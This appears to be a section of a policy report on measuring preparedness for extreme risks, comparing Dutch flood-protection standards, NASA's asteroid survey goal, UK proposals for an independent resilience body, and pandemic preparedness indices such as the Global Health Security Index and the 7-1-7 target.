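The UK has not had a systemic banking crisis since the FPC began work. This is weak evidence on its own, because 13 years without a crisis are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual crisis probability as high as 21%. The system's response to smaller shocks is more useful evidence.

Banks have coped well, continuing to lend through the pandemic, the rise in interest rates and the failure of Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank. When conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in 2026, they showed no sign of restricting lending to protect their capital, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). But during the pandemic the government supported wages and business loans, and the Bank provided cheap funding, so banks did not face the full shock. The FPC also cut the countercyclical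 buffer to zero, but it is hard to say how much this helped.

The record outside banking is worse. The Bank's 2023 strategy defines a stable system as one that "absorbs rather than amplifies shocks". In September 2022 pension funds amplified a shock so strongly that the Bank had to buy government bonds to stop the damage. Outsiders could see without a number that this part of the system was unstable by the Bank's own definition.

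The same funds did better in 2026. Hedge funds made the swings in government bond prices worse after the conflict began, but the market kept working. The FPC partly credited changes made since 2022, especially in liability-driven investment funds. This is some of the best evidence that its recommendations reduced a danger. However, the committee was assessing the results of its own advice, and the 2026 shock may have been easier to absorb.

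A definition in words is much less helpful in milder cases. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says that weaknesses in the system amplified some recent market movements but that the system as a whole was resilient. That may well be right, but the Bank has not said how much amplification would count as a failure. The report also warns of a growing risk that several weaknesses will cause trouble at once, which would test the banks far more severely than anything since 2013.

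## Dutch flood standards and the asteroid survey goal

Dutch law sets a limit on the chance of a flood, while the Bank of England has been given no such limit for banking crises. The US Congress has set a numerical goal for finding asteroids that could hit the Earth. The Dutch limit is a risk target, but the American goal is a proxy because it is based on the number of asteroids astronomers have found rather than the danger they pose.

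### A maximum probability for every stretch of dike

In 1953 a storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Until then, builders had raised dikes to match the highest recorded local water level. After the disaster, a government commission proposed that each dike should withstand a water level with a set chance of occurring in any year. For the province of South Holland, that chance became 1 in 10,000.

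The Dutch standard changed again in January 2017, from a water level to a probability of flooding, as the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017) explains. The new standard therefore also accounts for weak dikes that might give way before the water reaches the top. The law divides the country's main flood defences into stretches, now 237, and gives each a maximum annual probability of flooding, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000. A flood counts if it causes deaths or substantial economic damage. In practice, engineers apply a threshold of water at least 20 centimetres deep on average across a postcode area.

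Most stretches also have a stricter "alert value". Once the estimated probability of a flood exceeds this value, the minister must be told, and the stretch meets one of the conditions for a subsidy. The authority in charge should then have time to strengthen the dike before it falls below the legal standard. Every stretch must meet its standard by 2050.

### Deriving the permitted probability

The calculation starts with a basic level of protection. Nobody behind the main defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. That chance is:

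individual risk = *P* × *m* × (1 − *e*)

Here *P* is the annual probability of a flood, *m* is the probability that a person who is present will die, and *e* is the share of people who leave beforehand. The highest permitted probability of a flood is therefore:

*P* = 0.00001 / [*m* × (1 − *e*)]

Suppose a flood would kill 1% of the people present, and 35% of residents would leave in time. Then *P* is 0.00001 / (0.01 × 0.65), or about 1 in 650 a year. In a small, deep polder (low-lying land enclosed by dikes), water rises fast and might kill 10% of the people present. The limit there would be 1 in 10,000 a year if nobody could leave and 1 in 1,000 if 90% could, so the evacuation estimate can change the standard tenfold.

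This individual limit determines the standard for about a third of the stretches. For most of the others, a cost-benefit analysis justified a stricter standard. In *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, Kind calculated the economically efficient level for the whole country, which is the level that minimises the cost of strengthening dikes plus the expected cost of floods.

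For example, if a flood would cause €10 billion of damage, cutting its annual probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the expected damage from €10 million to €1 million a year. The official analysis discounted future costs by 5.5% a year and assumed economic growth of 1.9%. If damage grows at the same rate as the economy, saving €9 million a year is worth about €250 million today (€9 million divided by 0.036, the discount rate minus the growth rate), so the reduction in risk is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The official analysis also valued each death at €6.7 million.

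Neither calculation gives extra weight to a flood that kills thousands of people at once. The government therefore also considered group risk, the probability of very large numbers of deaths, and used it in setting the standards for six stretches in the southwest. If all the defences met their standards, the chance of a flood killing 10,000 people or more would be about 1 in 100,000 a year. The network stresses that no calculation can determine how much safety is enough, and that the final standards were a political decision.

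### The first national assessment

Regional water boards and a national agency, Rijkswaterstaat, manage the dikes and must assess them at least every 12 years. A government inspectorate, the ILT, checks that they follow the rules. ILT's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023) gives the first results under the new standards, as of the end of 2022:

| Result | Share of stretches |
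| --- | --- |
| Easily meets the legal standard and the alert value | 3% |
| Meets both | 25% |
| Meets the legal standard but not the alert value | 10% |
| Misses the legal standard | 36% |
| Misses it by a wide margin | 26% |

In total, 62% of the stretches fell short. A stretch can fall short without being about to collapse, because the standards allow for the population, economy and climate expected in 2050. The weakest points also determine the result for a whole stretch. The stretch containing the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges, fell short because of the embankments next to the barrier, although the barrier met its own requirement to close reliably. The results are better when measured by people instead of stretches. According to the Deltaprogramma, the national programme for water safety and supply, 80% of people had the basic level of protection in 2020.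 It expects only 83% to have it by 2030, which is slow progress towards the goal of protecting everyone by 2050.

The inspectorate used broad categories because the software could not yet produce precise probabilities. In *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1* (2024), the flood protection network (ENW in Dutch) examined ten stretches with a calculated flood probability above 1 in 10 a year. Some results in the national assessment were absurd, with calculated probabilities for some stretches as high as 1, which would mean a flood practically every year, although no main defence had breached for decades. A dike with a true annual probability of 1 in 10 would have only about a 4% chance of going 30 years without a flood.

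The main reason was that assessors began with cautious assumptions and stopped refining them once better data would no longer change a stretch's category. A dike counts as missing its standard by a wide margin if its flood probability is more than 30 times the limit. If the limit is 1 in 3,000, a dike falls in this category whether its probability is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5. The models also left out emergency repairs and some of the strength a dike still has after it starts to slide. ENW found that many of the ten stretches had passed the previous assessment on the same points for which the new models predicted failure, and that the stricter standards could not explain the difference.

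The categories are still useful for deciding which dikes to strengthen first, even if the probabilities behind them are poor estimates of risk. But engineers use the same basic models to design new dikes, so excessive caution also makes the repairs more expensive. Underestimates of risk could be more dangerous, and they are harder to find, because decades without a breach can show that an estimate of 1 in 5 is too high but not that an estimate of 1 in 5,000 is too low.

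### The bill for 2050

The estimated amount of work has changed considerably since the government began planning the new standards:

| Date of estimate | Dikes to strengthen | Cost up to 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | About 1,500 km | €8.5–13.8 billion |
| 2023 | Nearly 2,000 km | €15.7–32.9 billion |
| Late 2025 | About 1,400 km | €14–23 billion |

The first two rows come from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023), a letter to parliament, and the last from the same ministry's *Kamerbrief Waterveiligheid* (2026), which contains advice to the minister. They use different price levels, so the costs are not strictly comparable. But the length fell by almost 600 km in two years, far more than anyone could have rebuilt in that time. A shortfall in kilometres depends heavily on the models and on how much of each failing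 stretch needs work.

In 2023 the central cost estimate was about €24 billion. The state and the water boards, which share the cost equally, were due to contribute €12.6 billion by 2050, and the minister told parliament that the deadline was "under pressure". A €2.5 billion shortfall then emerged for 2030–36. The water boards offered to pay half, according to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Funding is now in place until 2036, and the government has until 2030 to decide whether to add more.

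The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026) reports that 230 km of the 1,400 km met the standard after ten years of the joint programme, an average of 23 km a year. Finishing the other 1,170 km by 2050 would take about 49 km a year, more than twice that pace. The letter also reports that the programme has missed some milestones and that costs are rising faster than inflation. The government has nevertheless told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the work is generally on schedule, a claim that is harder to believe because the pace has not yet picked up.

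The same letter announced plans to relax some of the standards. On the island of Schiermonnikoog, the limit would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, and most of the planned strengthening there would become unnecessary. The minister said that the original calculations had underestimated how many people could reach safety in time, particularly on the islands, and that newer simulations predicted fewer deaths in some areas. Regional leaders wanted an exception for the islands, but the minister refused, arguing that unnecessarily strict standards would take money from dikes that urgently needed it.

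A government short of money has an incentive to conclude that it needs fewer dikes. But the limit on individual risk stays at 1 in 100,000, and the original agreement included a review of the standards every 12 years. The water boards concerned accept the method, though they worry about explaining it to residents. Parliament received the technical analyses, so critics can challenge the new evacuation estimates directly. They have reason to look closely, because research on one Dutch river area found an uncertainty of about 70% in the standards, with estimates of damage and evacuation contributing most.

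### The Delta Commissioner

The Delta Commissioner, currently Co Verdaas, proposes a programme each year for flood safety, fresh water and adapting land use to the climate. Under the Water Act, the minister presents it to parliament on Budget Day in September. The same document includes the cabinet's response to the commissioner's advice, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Aanbieding Deltaprogramma 2026 en conceptkabinetsreactie DP2026 aan RFL* (2025), so MPs receive the advice, the response and the budget on the same day. The commissioner is more closely involved in the work than the UK's Climate Change Committee, since ministers, provinces and water boards carry out the programme together.

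The Delta Programme expects measures between 2015 and 2050 to cost about €38 billion, against a budget of €29 billion (English summary for 2026). In 2025 the Delta commissioner, Verdaas, advised the government to examine long-term funding (Eerste Kamer, 2025). A year later, after a severe drought, he told the cabinet that the country had to step up its efforts considerably (Deltaprogramma, *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen*, 2026). DutchNews (2026) reports a call to double spending on water, from about 1% to at least 2% of GDP.

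In November 2026 Verdaas told MPs that it should not be necessary to lobby for the billions needed to keep the country dry, according to Drimble's *Deltacommissaris laakt lobbyen voor budget grote waterwerken* (2026). Few advisers could have a stronger basis for their advice than a legal limit for every dike, a deadline and a guaranteed reply. The commissioner still has to argue for the money, because the law sets how safe the dikes must be but leaves much of the funding for later governments to decide.

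It is also hard to tell how much the standards have achieved on their own. The Netherlands has had water boards since the Middle Ages, and it strengthened its river dikes after high water forced 250,000 people to evacuate in 1995. A country so exposed to flooding would probably spend heavily on dikes even if it set no standard for each stretch. The standards have had a clearer effect on where the money goes, since the programme deals with the largest risks first.

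### Counting asteroids nobody has seen

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to the Earth's. Congress first gave NASA, the US space agency, until 2008 to find 90% of those at least 1 km across, which could affect the whole planet. NASA was close to that goal by 2009, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). In 2005 Congress also gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region.

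To know whether they have found 90% of the objects, astronomers need to estimate how many they have missed. They can do this by checking how often a survey picks up objects that are already in the catalogue. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose one survey finds 500 asteroids, and a second, independent survey also finds 500, of which 250 are already known. The second survey suggests that the first found half of the population, so the total is about 1,000. In general:

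*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *N* is the estimated population, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each survey, and *m* is the number found by both.

The formula assumes that every asteroid is equally easy to find, but dark ones reflect little sunlight and ordinary telescopes often miss them. Suppose there are 500 bright asteroids and 500 dark ones, and two surveys each find 80% of the bright ones and 20% of the dark ones. Each survey finds 500 asteroids, and about 340 of them appear in both. The formula then gives a total of about 735, so the first survey appears to have found 68% of the population when it has found half. Astronomers therefore have to model which objects their telescopes tend to miss. They also have to estimate sizes, because a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one.

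Even for the largest asteroids, a modest change in the estimated total could determine whether NASA has met the 90% goal. Spacewatch, an asteroid survey project in Arizona, estimates that there are about 1,000 asteroids over 1 km, and says that about 95% have been found and none is a current threat. NASA's catalogue contains 876 of them, according to Particle News' *NASA warns 15,000 medium near-Earth asteroids remain untracked*. That is 95% of 920 but only 88% of 1,000.

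NASA is only about halfway to its goal for objects over 140 metres, six years after the deadline. Its planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said in February 2026 that the agency had located about 40% of roughly 25,000 such objects, according to The Washington Times (2026). Particle News gives a catalogue count of 11,493, which would be 46% of that total.

### The missed deadline and the new telescope

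Congress set the 2020 goal without funding a survey that could meet it. Reviewers later concluded that a ground-based telescope shared with other projects could finish the work before 2034, and that the telescope and a space mission together could finish it well before 2030.

The space mission is NEO Surveyor, a telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, which makes dark ones easier to find. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that a lack of funding forced NASA to revise the project in 2022. The estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the planned launch moved from 2026 to 2028. NASA now hopes to launch in 2027. The telescope should reach the 90% goal after 10 to 12 years of operation, so NASA is likely to meet the goal between 2037 and 2040, 17 to 20 years after the 2020 deadline.

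At a House of Representatives hearing on the survey, subcommittee chairman Mike Haridopolos pointed out that NASA had found about 44% of the objects, less than half its goal, according to Inside Outer Space. That figure made it easy to criticize NASA. But NASA depends on Congress for its budget, so Congress was partly responsible for the delay even as it demanded an explanation.

The goal probably helped get the telescope built. NASA had an unfinished legal task, auditors could judge the project against it, and supporters could show that existing telescopes were too slow. It's less clear that the 2020 deadline achieved anything, since the money came too late for NASA to meet it.

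Even a complete survey would not stop an asteroid. If astronomers find one and calculate that it will miss, the estimated risk falls, although that asteroid was never going to hit the Earth. If they find one on course for the Earth, people still have to deflect it or evacuate the area. In 2022 NASA showed that deflection might be possible by crashing its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and changing its path, but officials say no spacecraft is ready to do the same in an emergency. NASA could therefore meet its 90% goal and the country could still be unable to deflect an asteroid that the survey had found.

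### Why these hazards could have numbers

Floods and asteroids both follow well-understood physics. Engineers can calculate how water pressure makes a dike slide, and astronomers can predict most asteroid orbits decades ahead. Reactor safety goals depend on similar engineering models.

Researchers can also use records of smaller events to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Rivers rise every winter, so engineers can compare ordinary high water with rarer peaks, such as the record flow on the Rhine in 1926. Satellites regularly detect small asteroids breaking up in the atmosphere. However, a century of river data is limited evidence for setting a standard of 1 in 10,000 years.

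Floods and asteroids do not adapt to efforts to guard against them. The Dutch government can publish a map of its weak dikes without making the next storm more likely to strike there, and searching for asteroids does not change their orbits. Past frequencies would be a much worse guide to the risk from an enemy who could read the same map and choose where to attack.

The work also divides into small parts. Each dike has an authority responsible for it, and each newly discovered asteroid reduces the number left to find, so officials can show progress every year without waiting for a disaster. This is probably the easiest feature to copy, because many kinds of preparation can be split into tasks, each with a responsible body and a deadline. The UK, for example, has no agreed national target, but it could set a limit on flood risk for each area.

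Adding up the flood risk from each section of dike may not give the risk to the whole country. *BREACH-METHOD* (Kolen and Nicolai, 2025) criticises the standard Dutch method for treating sections as independent. One breach can lower the river and protect places downstream, while a single storm can threaten much of the coast. Dutch law sets a maximum flood probability for each section, but none for a disaster that overwhelms many sections at once.

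## The proposed UK preparedness body

Since 2021, several experts and official inquiries have called for an independent body to oversee the UK's preparations for extreme risks of every kind, including pandemics, power failures and AI. They described whom this body would advise, but most did not say what it would measure preparedness against. By contrast, Dutch engineers can calculate a permitted probability of flooding for one dike, because they know what it protects and roughly how it could fail.

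### Four designs

The philosopher Toby Ord drew up the first design at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) uses a structure from finance that separates the people who manage risks from those who oversee them and those who audit the system. Eight small units inside government departments would manage risks such as AI and electricity grid failure. A chief risk officer would assign risks to ministers and hold them to account. A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, with 13 staff and a budget of about £1 million a year, would audit the system and advise the chief risk officer.

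In December 2021 the House of Lords committee on extreme risks proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, also under a chief risk officer. A year later the government published a Resilience Framework that did not mention such an officer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued for an independent resilience institute in its *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* and called the Climate Change Committee "a useful model".

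The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, backed the idea in July 2024. Its tenth recommendation was for a statutory body to advise the UK and devolved governments, assess national preparedness, and recommend the capabilities the country would need. The inquiry asked for an interim version within 12 months.

| Proposal | Who would receive the findings | What the body would measure against |
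| --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | The chief risk officer | No overall standard |
| House of Lords committee | Parliament | Standards and required capabilities, which the Office would set |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Parliament, if it followed the climate model | No overall standard |
| Covid-19 Inquiry | The UK and devolved governments | No overall standard |

Only the Lords committee specified a way to measure preparedness, and it left the details to the new Office. The Office would set a standard for what departments should be able to do in an emergency and audit them against that standard every year. The government would then base a spending target on the capabilities required. Lord Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, had told the committee that the public risk register mentioned £5 billion or £6 billion for flood relief without showing whether that was the right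 amount.

However, the Office would have written these standards itself, so ministers could deny responsibility for them, as they can for many of the Climate Change Committee's adaptation targets.

Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, suggested a simpler test to the same committee, in which a statutory body would check every year whether the government had acted on its recommendations. He doubted that a minister for resilience could do the job, because the Treasury would underfund the post and no such minister would be senior enough to overrule the chancellor.

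The Centre for Long-Term Resilience praised the Climate Change Committee for its legal basis, its position outside government, its expertise and its reports to Parliament, but did not mention carbon budgets. The committee has the same four features when it advises on adaptation, where it has struggled to show how far the government falls short. Copying the institution would therefore not solve the problem of measurement.

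The inquiry proposed something close to a comply-or-explain rule. Under its eighth recommendation, each government would report to its legislature at least every three years, listing the advice it had received on these risks and whether it had accepted or rejected that advice. The report would also compare the cost of living with each risk to the cost of acting against it. The inquiry did not explicitly require reasons for a rejection, but critics could have used the cost comparison to ask for them.

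### Why one in six cannot be the anchor

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, a disaster from which recovery would be impossible, at one in six over the next 100 years. He used this estimate to argue for action and did not propose it as a target. The table gives his estimates for the main sources of risk. The last column shows what the combined risk would be if the world halved the risk from each source on its own, assuming that the risks are independent.

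| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Combined risk after halving it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 | 13.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 16.4% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 16.4% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 17.0% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% |

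The estimates combine to 17.8%, or about one in six. Halving the risk from engineered pandemics worldwide would be an extraordinary achievement, but the total would still round to one in six. Halving the risk of nuclear war would leave the total at 17.8% to one decimal place. The UK controls only part of any of these risks, so its policies would usually have an even smaller effect.

Nobody could independently check a change in the estimated risk. Ord's written evidence to the Lords committee, *Three lines of defence*, describes the figures as "rough personal estimates, and other experts will differ". Ord can revise them when he learns something new, but he gives no procedure that another person could follow to get the same answer. If an adviser told Parliament that the risk had risen from 16% to 17%, a minister could reasonably say that only the adviser's opinion had changed.

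Waiting for evidence would not settle the argument either. A constant risk of one in six per century would be about 0.18% a year. By the formula for events that have not yet happened, concluding with 95% confidence that the risk was lower would take more than 1,600 years without a catastrophe.

The Dutch flood models show that a calculated probability can also be badly wrong, but Dutch engineers can measure a dike, find the faulty assumption and run the model again. Ord's estimate for AI is not based on comparable measurements. It may still justify spending money on the problem, since a government can decide that a danger is serious without a precise probability.

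Parts of Ord's proposal would be much easier to audit. For example, he wanted the UK to screen all synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens. An auditor could check whether that was happening without taking a view on the chance of human extinction.

### From a statutory body to expert panels

The 2022 Resilience Framework strengthened oversight inside government. It introduced a head of resilience, a new directorate and an annual statement to Parliament, which the deputy prime minister first gave in December 2023.

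In its January reply to the inquiry's report, the new Labour government accepted that independent strategic advice and assessment were essential (UK Government, 2025). But it insisted that ministers would remain responsible for policy and for allocating money, and said it needed more time to find the right arrangement.

Six months later, the government turned down the statutory body. In its July update on the inquiry's recommendations, the UK Government (2025) agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny but did not consider a new body "necessary". In the Resilience Action Plan, published the same day, the UK Government (2025) added that it could not outsource responsibility for its plans and preparations.

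The government promised expert panels instead. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, would instruct the UK Resilience Academy to convene them. Each panel would have a chair from outside government and would examine one major risk, reading the plans and interviewing officials. The government would publish each panel's conclusions and report what it had done in response, unless security classification prevented this.

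That promise is only a policy commitment, so ministers could withdraw it without changing the law. The government could also give an account of its actions without explaining why it has done nothing about a particular recommendation.

Panels that examine one risk at a time may be good at finding weaknesses, because their members can be specialists in that risk. They are less suited to measuring a shortfall over time. The Climate Change Committee can report on the same gap every year and embarrass the same department, but a panel on power failures may disband long before anyone knows whether the government has followed its advice.

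The panels, due to begin work in April 2026, are also behind schedule. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), an implementation report from July, records a pilot in December 2025 but describes the full programme as still to come.

Outsiders can follow individual recommendations without a measure of resilience. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) includes a public dashboard, and *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* introduces one from the campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK.

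Someone still has to decide when a recommendation is complete. In July 2025 the government marked the recommendation for regular reports to Parliament as closed because it already made an annual statement. It described that statement as covering current risks, performance and preparedness, but did not mention the comparison of costs or the list of accepted and rejected advice, which would have been the most useful parts for holding ministers to account.

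### The missing baseline

In the Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government admitted that it had no common method for measuring overall national resilience. It said a benchmark would help it judge whether the plan was working and choose between investments to address different risks. The National Audit Office had made a similar point about weather risks two years earlier.

The government promised to develop a "resilience baseline" for the whole UK. It would combine indicators for individuals, households, local areas and the country, such as training and exercises, community capacity and organisational resilience.

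A baseline would show how prepared the country is, but an adviser also needs to know how prepared it should be. If 40% of households have enough water for three days, for example, that is a shortfall only if someone has set a higher target, such as 70%. The government has promised to measure the baseline but has not committed to a target.

If the baseline combined the indicators into a single score, more training courses could raise that score while the country lost its ability to treat mass casualties. Separate scores would make such a loss easier to see, although ministers would have more figures to choose from when they wanted to report good news.

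The government found few overall measures abroad. One it liked was a matrix that the research organisation RAND developed for the Netherlands. Experts use it to judge how well a system prepares for a shock, absorbs it, recovers and adapts, considering the physical, informational, cognitive and social aspects of each stage. The government called the matrix data-driven and replicable, but it relies on expert judgement, so two groups might well disagree, as experts do about existential risk. They would at least be judging arrangements they could inspect.

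A year later the Cabinet Office reported on the promise of a comprehensive assessment. The only item under that heading was an index, due to be piloted in 2026, of how well critical infrastructure can withstand cyber-attacks. The report did not mention the wider baseline. Work on it may be continuing, but the public had neither a baseline nor a new date for one.

### Measurements inside government

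The government has more detailed information about its own readiness than it publishes. Its National Capabilities Assessment compares 23 response capabilities with the government's reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026, for the first time, it included a dedicated red team to challenge the official conclusions. The Cabinet Office says the government is now dealing with weaknesses the assessment found across the system, but it calls the assessment internal and gives no results.

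This is close to having an anchor (a required level) and a shortfall (the gap below it), but outsiders can see neither. For these capabilities, secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to independent oversight than the difficulty of measurement.

Some of the secrecy is easy to justify. A report that hospitals in a particular city could not cope with a chemical attack might help someone planning one. But the government's parallel assessment of local areas covers floods, animal disease and excess deaths as well as terrorism and cyber-attacks. Publishing a grade for flood response would help an enemy very little. An independent body with security clearance could examine everything and publish what was safe. The National Audit Office could also do this to some extent.

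Even full publication would leave two gaps. First, a capability can look adequate because the scenario is too mild or of the wrong kind. The UK's worst-case pandemic scenario before COVID-19 was for influenza, and the government is now reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. Second, the assessment concerns emergency response, so it would reveal little about whether the country was helping to prevent a catastrophe. Prevention matters most for disasters too large for any emergency service to handle, including one caused by AI, the largest risk in Ord's estimate.

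### Did the lack of a measure cause the refusal?

The government refused to create the statutory body, citing ministerial responsibility. Within a few paragraphs of that refusal in the same document, it admitted that it could not measure resilience, but it did not connect the two.

That reason does not fit the recommendation very well. The inquiry asked for a body that would advise, assess and recommend, and ministers would still have made the decisions. The Climate Change Committee and the Office for Budget Responsibility already work this way. Ministers may have worried that a permanent body with Parliament's authority would limit their choices in practice. But the panels will also scrutinise ministers' plans, and the government does not regard that as outsourcing.

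There is little evidence that a measure of resilience would have changed the government's decision to reject the body. Parliament gave the Climate Change Committee its role on adaptation without numerical targets, and gave the Financial Policy Committee an unquantified objective. The government also rejected the inquiry's proposals to end the system in which a lead department takes charge of each risk and to write a single strategy for the whole UK. Neither decision depended on being able to measure resilience. A preference for existing arrangements explains all three refusals better than the lack of a measure does.

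Cost may also have influenced the government, though it did not say so. The body would have been cheap to run, if Ord's estimate for his institute is any guide. Following its recommendations could have cost far more, especially if it could show publicly which capabilities the country lacked. If cost did matter, a good measure of preparedness would have made ministers less willing to create the body.

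The lack of a measure of preparedness probably made the refusal easier to defend. Critics can point out that no interim body existed by July 2025 and that the panels did not start on schedule, but they cannot show how much less prepared the country is as a result.

### A benchmark ministers have already accepted

A second Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, reported on the subject in November 2026. *Are we ready?* (2026) found that plans needed a clear picture of what preparedness should look like for the country, regions and households. According to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee's key recommendations include a single strategy with measurable objectives, a cabinet minister solely for resilience and a chief resilience officer, but not an independent statutory body.

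The committee also wants the government to publish its performance against NATO's seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness and explain how it will deal with any gaps. The requirements cover matters such as energy, food and water supplies, communications and the ability to handle mass casualties. The government had already said in 2025 that it was developing national resilience goals in line with them.

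This suggestion comes closest so far to comply or explain with an anchor, because ministers could not dismiss NATO's seven requirements as an adviser's invention. Somebody would still have to turn a phrase such as "resilient energy supplies" into a test the UK could fail, for instance by specifying how long hospitals must run without the grid. NATO also designed the requirements to keep a country functioning in a crisis or a war, so a government could meet all seven without making an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster less likely.

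## Pandemic preparedness measures

An adviser on pandemics would not have to invent a measure, because researchers and health agencies have already built several. They fall into four groups:

| Measure | What it records | Who scores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composite scores | Dozens of national capacities, such as laboratories and emergency plans | Researchers, or foreign experts working with the government |
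| The 7-1-7 target | Days taken to detect, report and respond to real outbreaks | Public health officials |
| The 100 Days Mission | Progress towards having tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days | An international secretariat |
| Stockpiles and exercises | Supplies in store, and performance in a simulated pandemic | The government that runs them |

The 7-1-7 target is the pandemic measure closest to a carbon budget, because outbreaks happen every year and officials can time each one. But it covers only about the first two weeks of an outbreak, so an adviser would need other measures too.

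### Scores for whole countries

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100. Its developers, who include the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the US, used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country. A government could therefore gain points by publishing an untested plan.

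The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). A government volunteers for it and scores itself, then foreign experts visit to review the scores with its officials. The second edition has 49 indicators, each scored from 1 to 5. The experts can ask awkward questions, but they depend on the government's cooperation, and years can pass between visits. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) criticise the JEE as a static measure of capacity that does not assess how a system works under real conditions.

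In the 2019 Global Health Security Index, the US ranked first with a score of 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. COVID-19 then killed more than a million people in the US and over 200,000 in the UK. The ranking damaged trust in the index because anyone could compare the scores with the news.

The index's developers replied that a score measures the tools a country has, not whether its leaders will use them, and that the US had scored poorly on access to healthcare. This is a reasonable defence of the index as research, but it doesn't help an adviser much, because in January 2020 a British minister could still have cited the UK's second place in the world as a reason to spend nothing more.

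Early studies seemed to confirm the critics' view. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares both scores with COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic. The correlations should have been negative if preparation had saved lives, but they were weakly positive, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE. The two scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82), but neither predicted which countries would report fewer deaths.

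Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between countries' preparedness scores and death rates reversed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among the larger EU countries and the UK, it was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. One possible reason is that the virus reached well-connected countries first, while later deaths depended more on vaccination.

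Official death counts can also mislead because countries record different shares of their deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90 of the deaths, while a badly prepared one loses 150 and records 60. The second country would look safer in the official figures. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this under-recording and then for age, since COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones. The results below cover the first 300 days after each country's first case and hold national income constant.

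| Deaths compared | Death rate where the index score was 10% higher | Range of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Also corrected for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* also attributes much of the early paradox to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, used excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in a normal year. After adjusting for age and income, they found lower mortality in countries with higher scores when they used one research institute's estimates, but not when they used those of the WHO or The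 Economist.

The index was probably better than it looked in 2020, but it would still make a poor annual target. On the corrected figures, a 1% higher score is associated with about 1% fewer deaths, and the true effect could be zero. The figures also compare different countries, so they cannot show that a country becomes safer by raising its own score. An adviser therefore could not tell Parliament whether a rise in the UK's score from 77 to 78 mattered.

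### Timing real outbreaks

Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021. It sets three time limits:

- **Detection:** someone records the outbreak within seven days of its emergence. For a disease that is already present, the clock starts when cases rise above a set baseline. For a new one, it starts when the first known patient develops symptoms.
- **Notification:** the responsible health authority hears about it within one day of detection.
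- **Response:** the authorities complete up to seven early actions within seven days of notification. These include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and informing the public.

A clinic might record a measles outbreak five days after it starts and report it the next day. If the early response actions then take another ten days to complete, the handling of the outbreak meets two time limits but fails overall.

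Bochner and colleagues applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) examines Liberia after it adopted the target. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Thailand.

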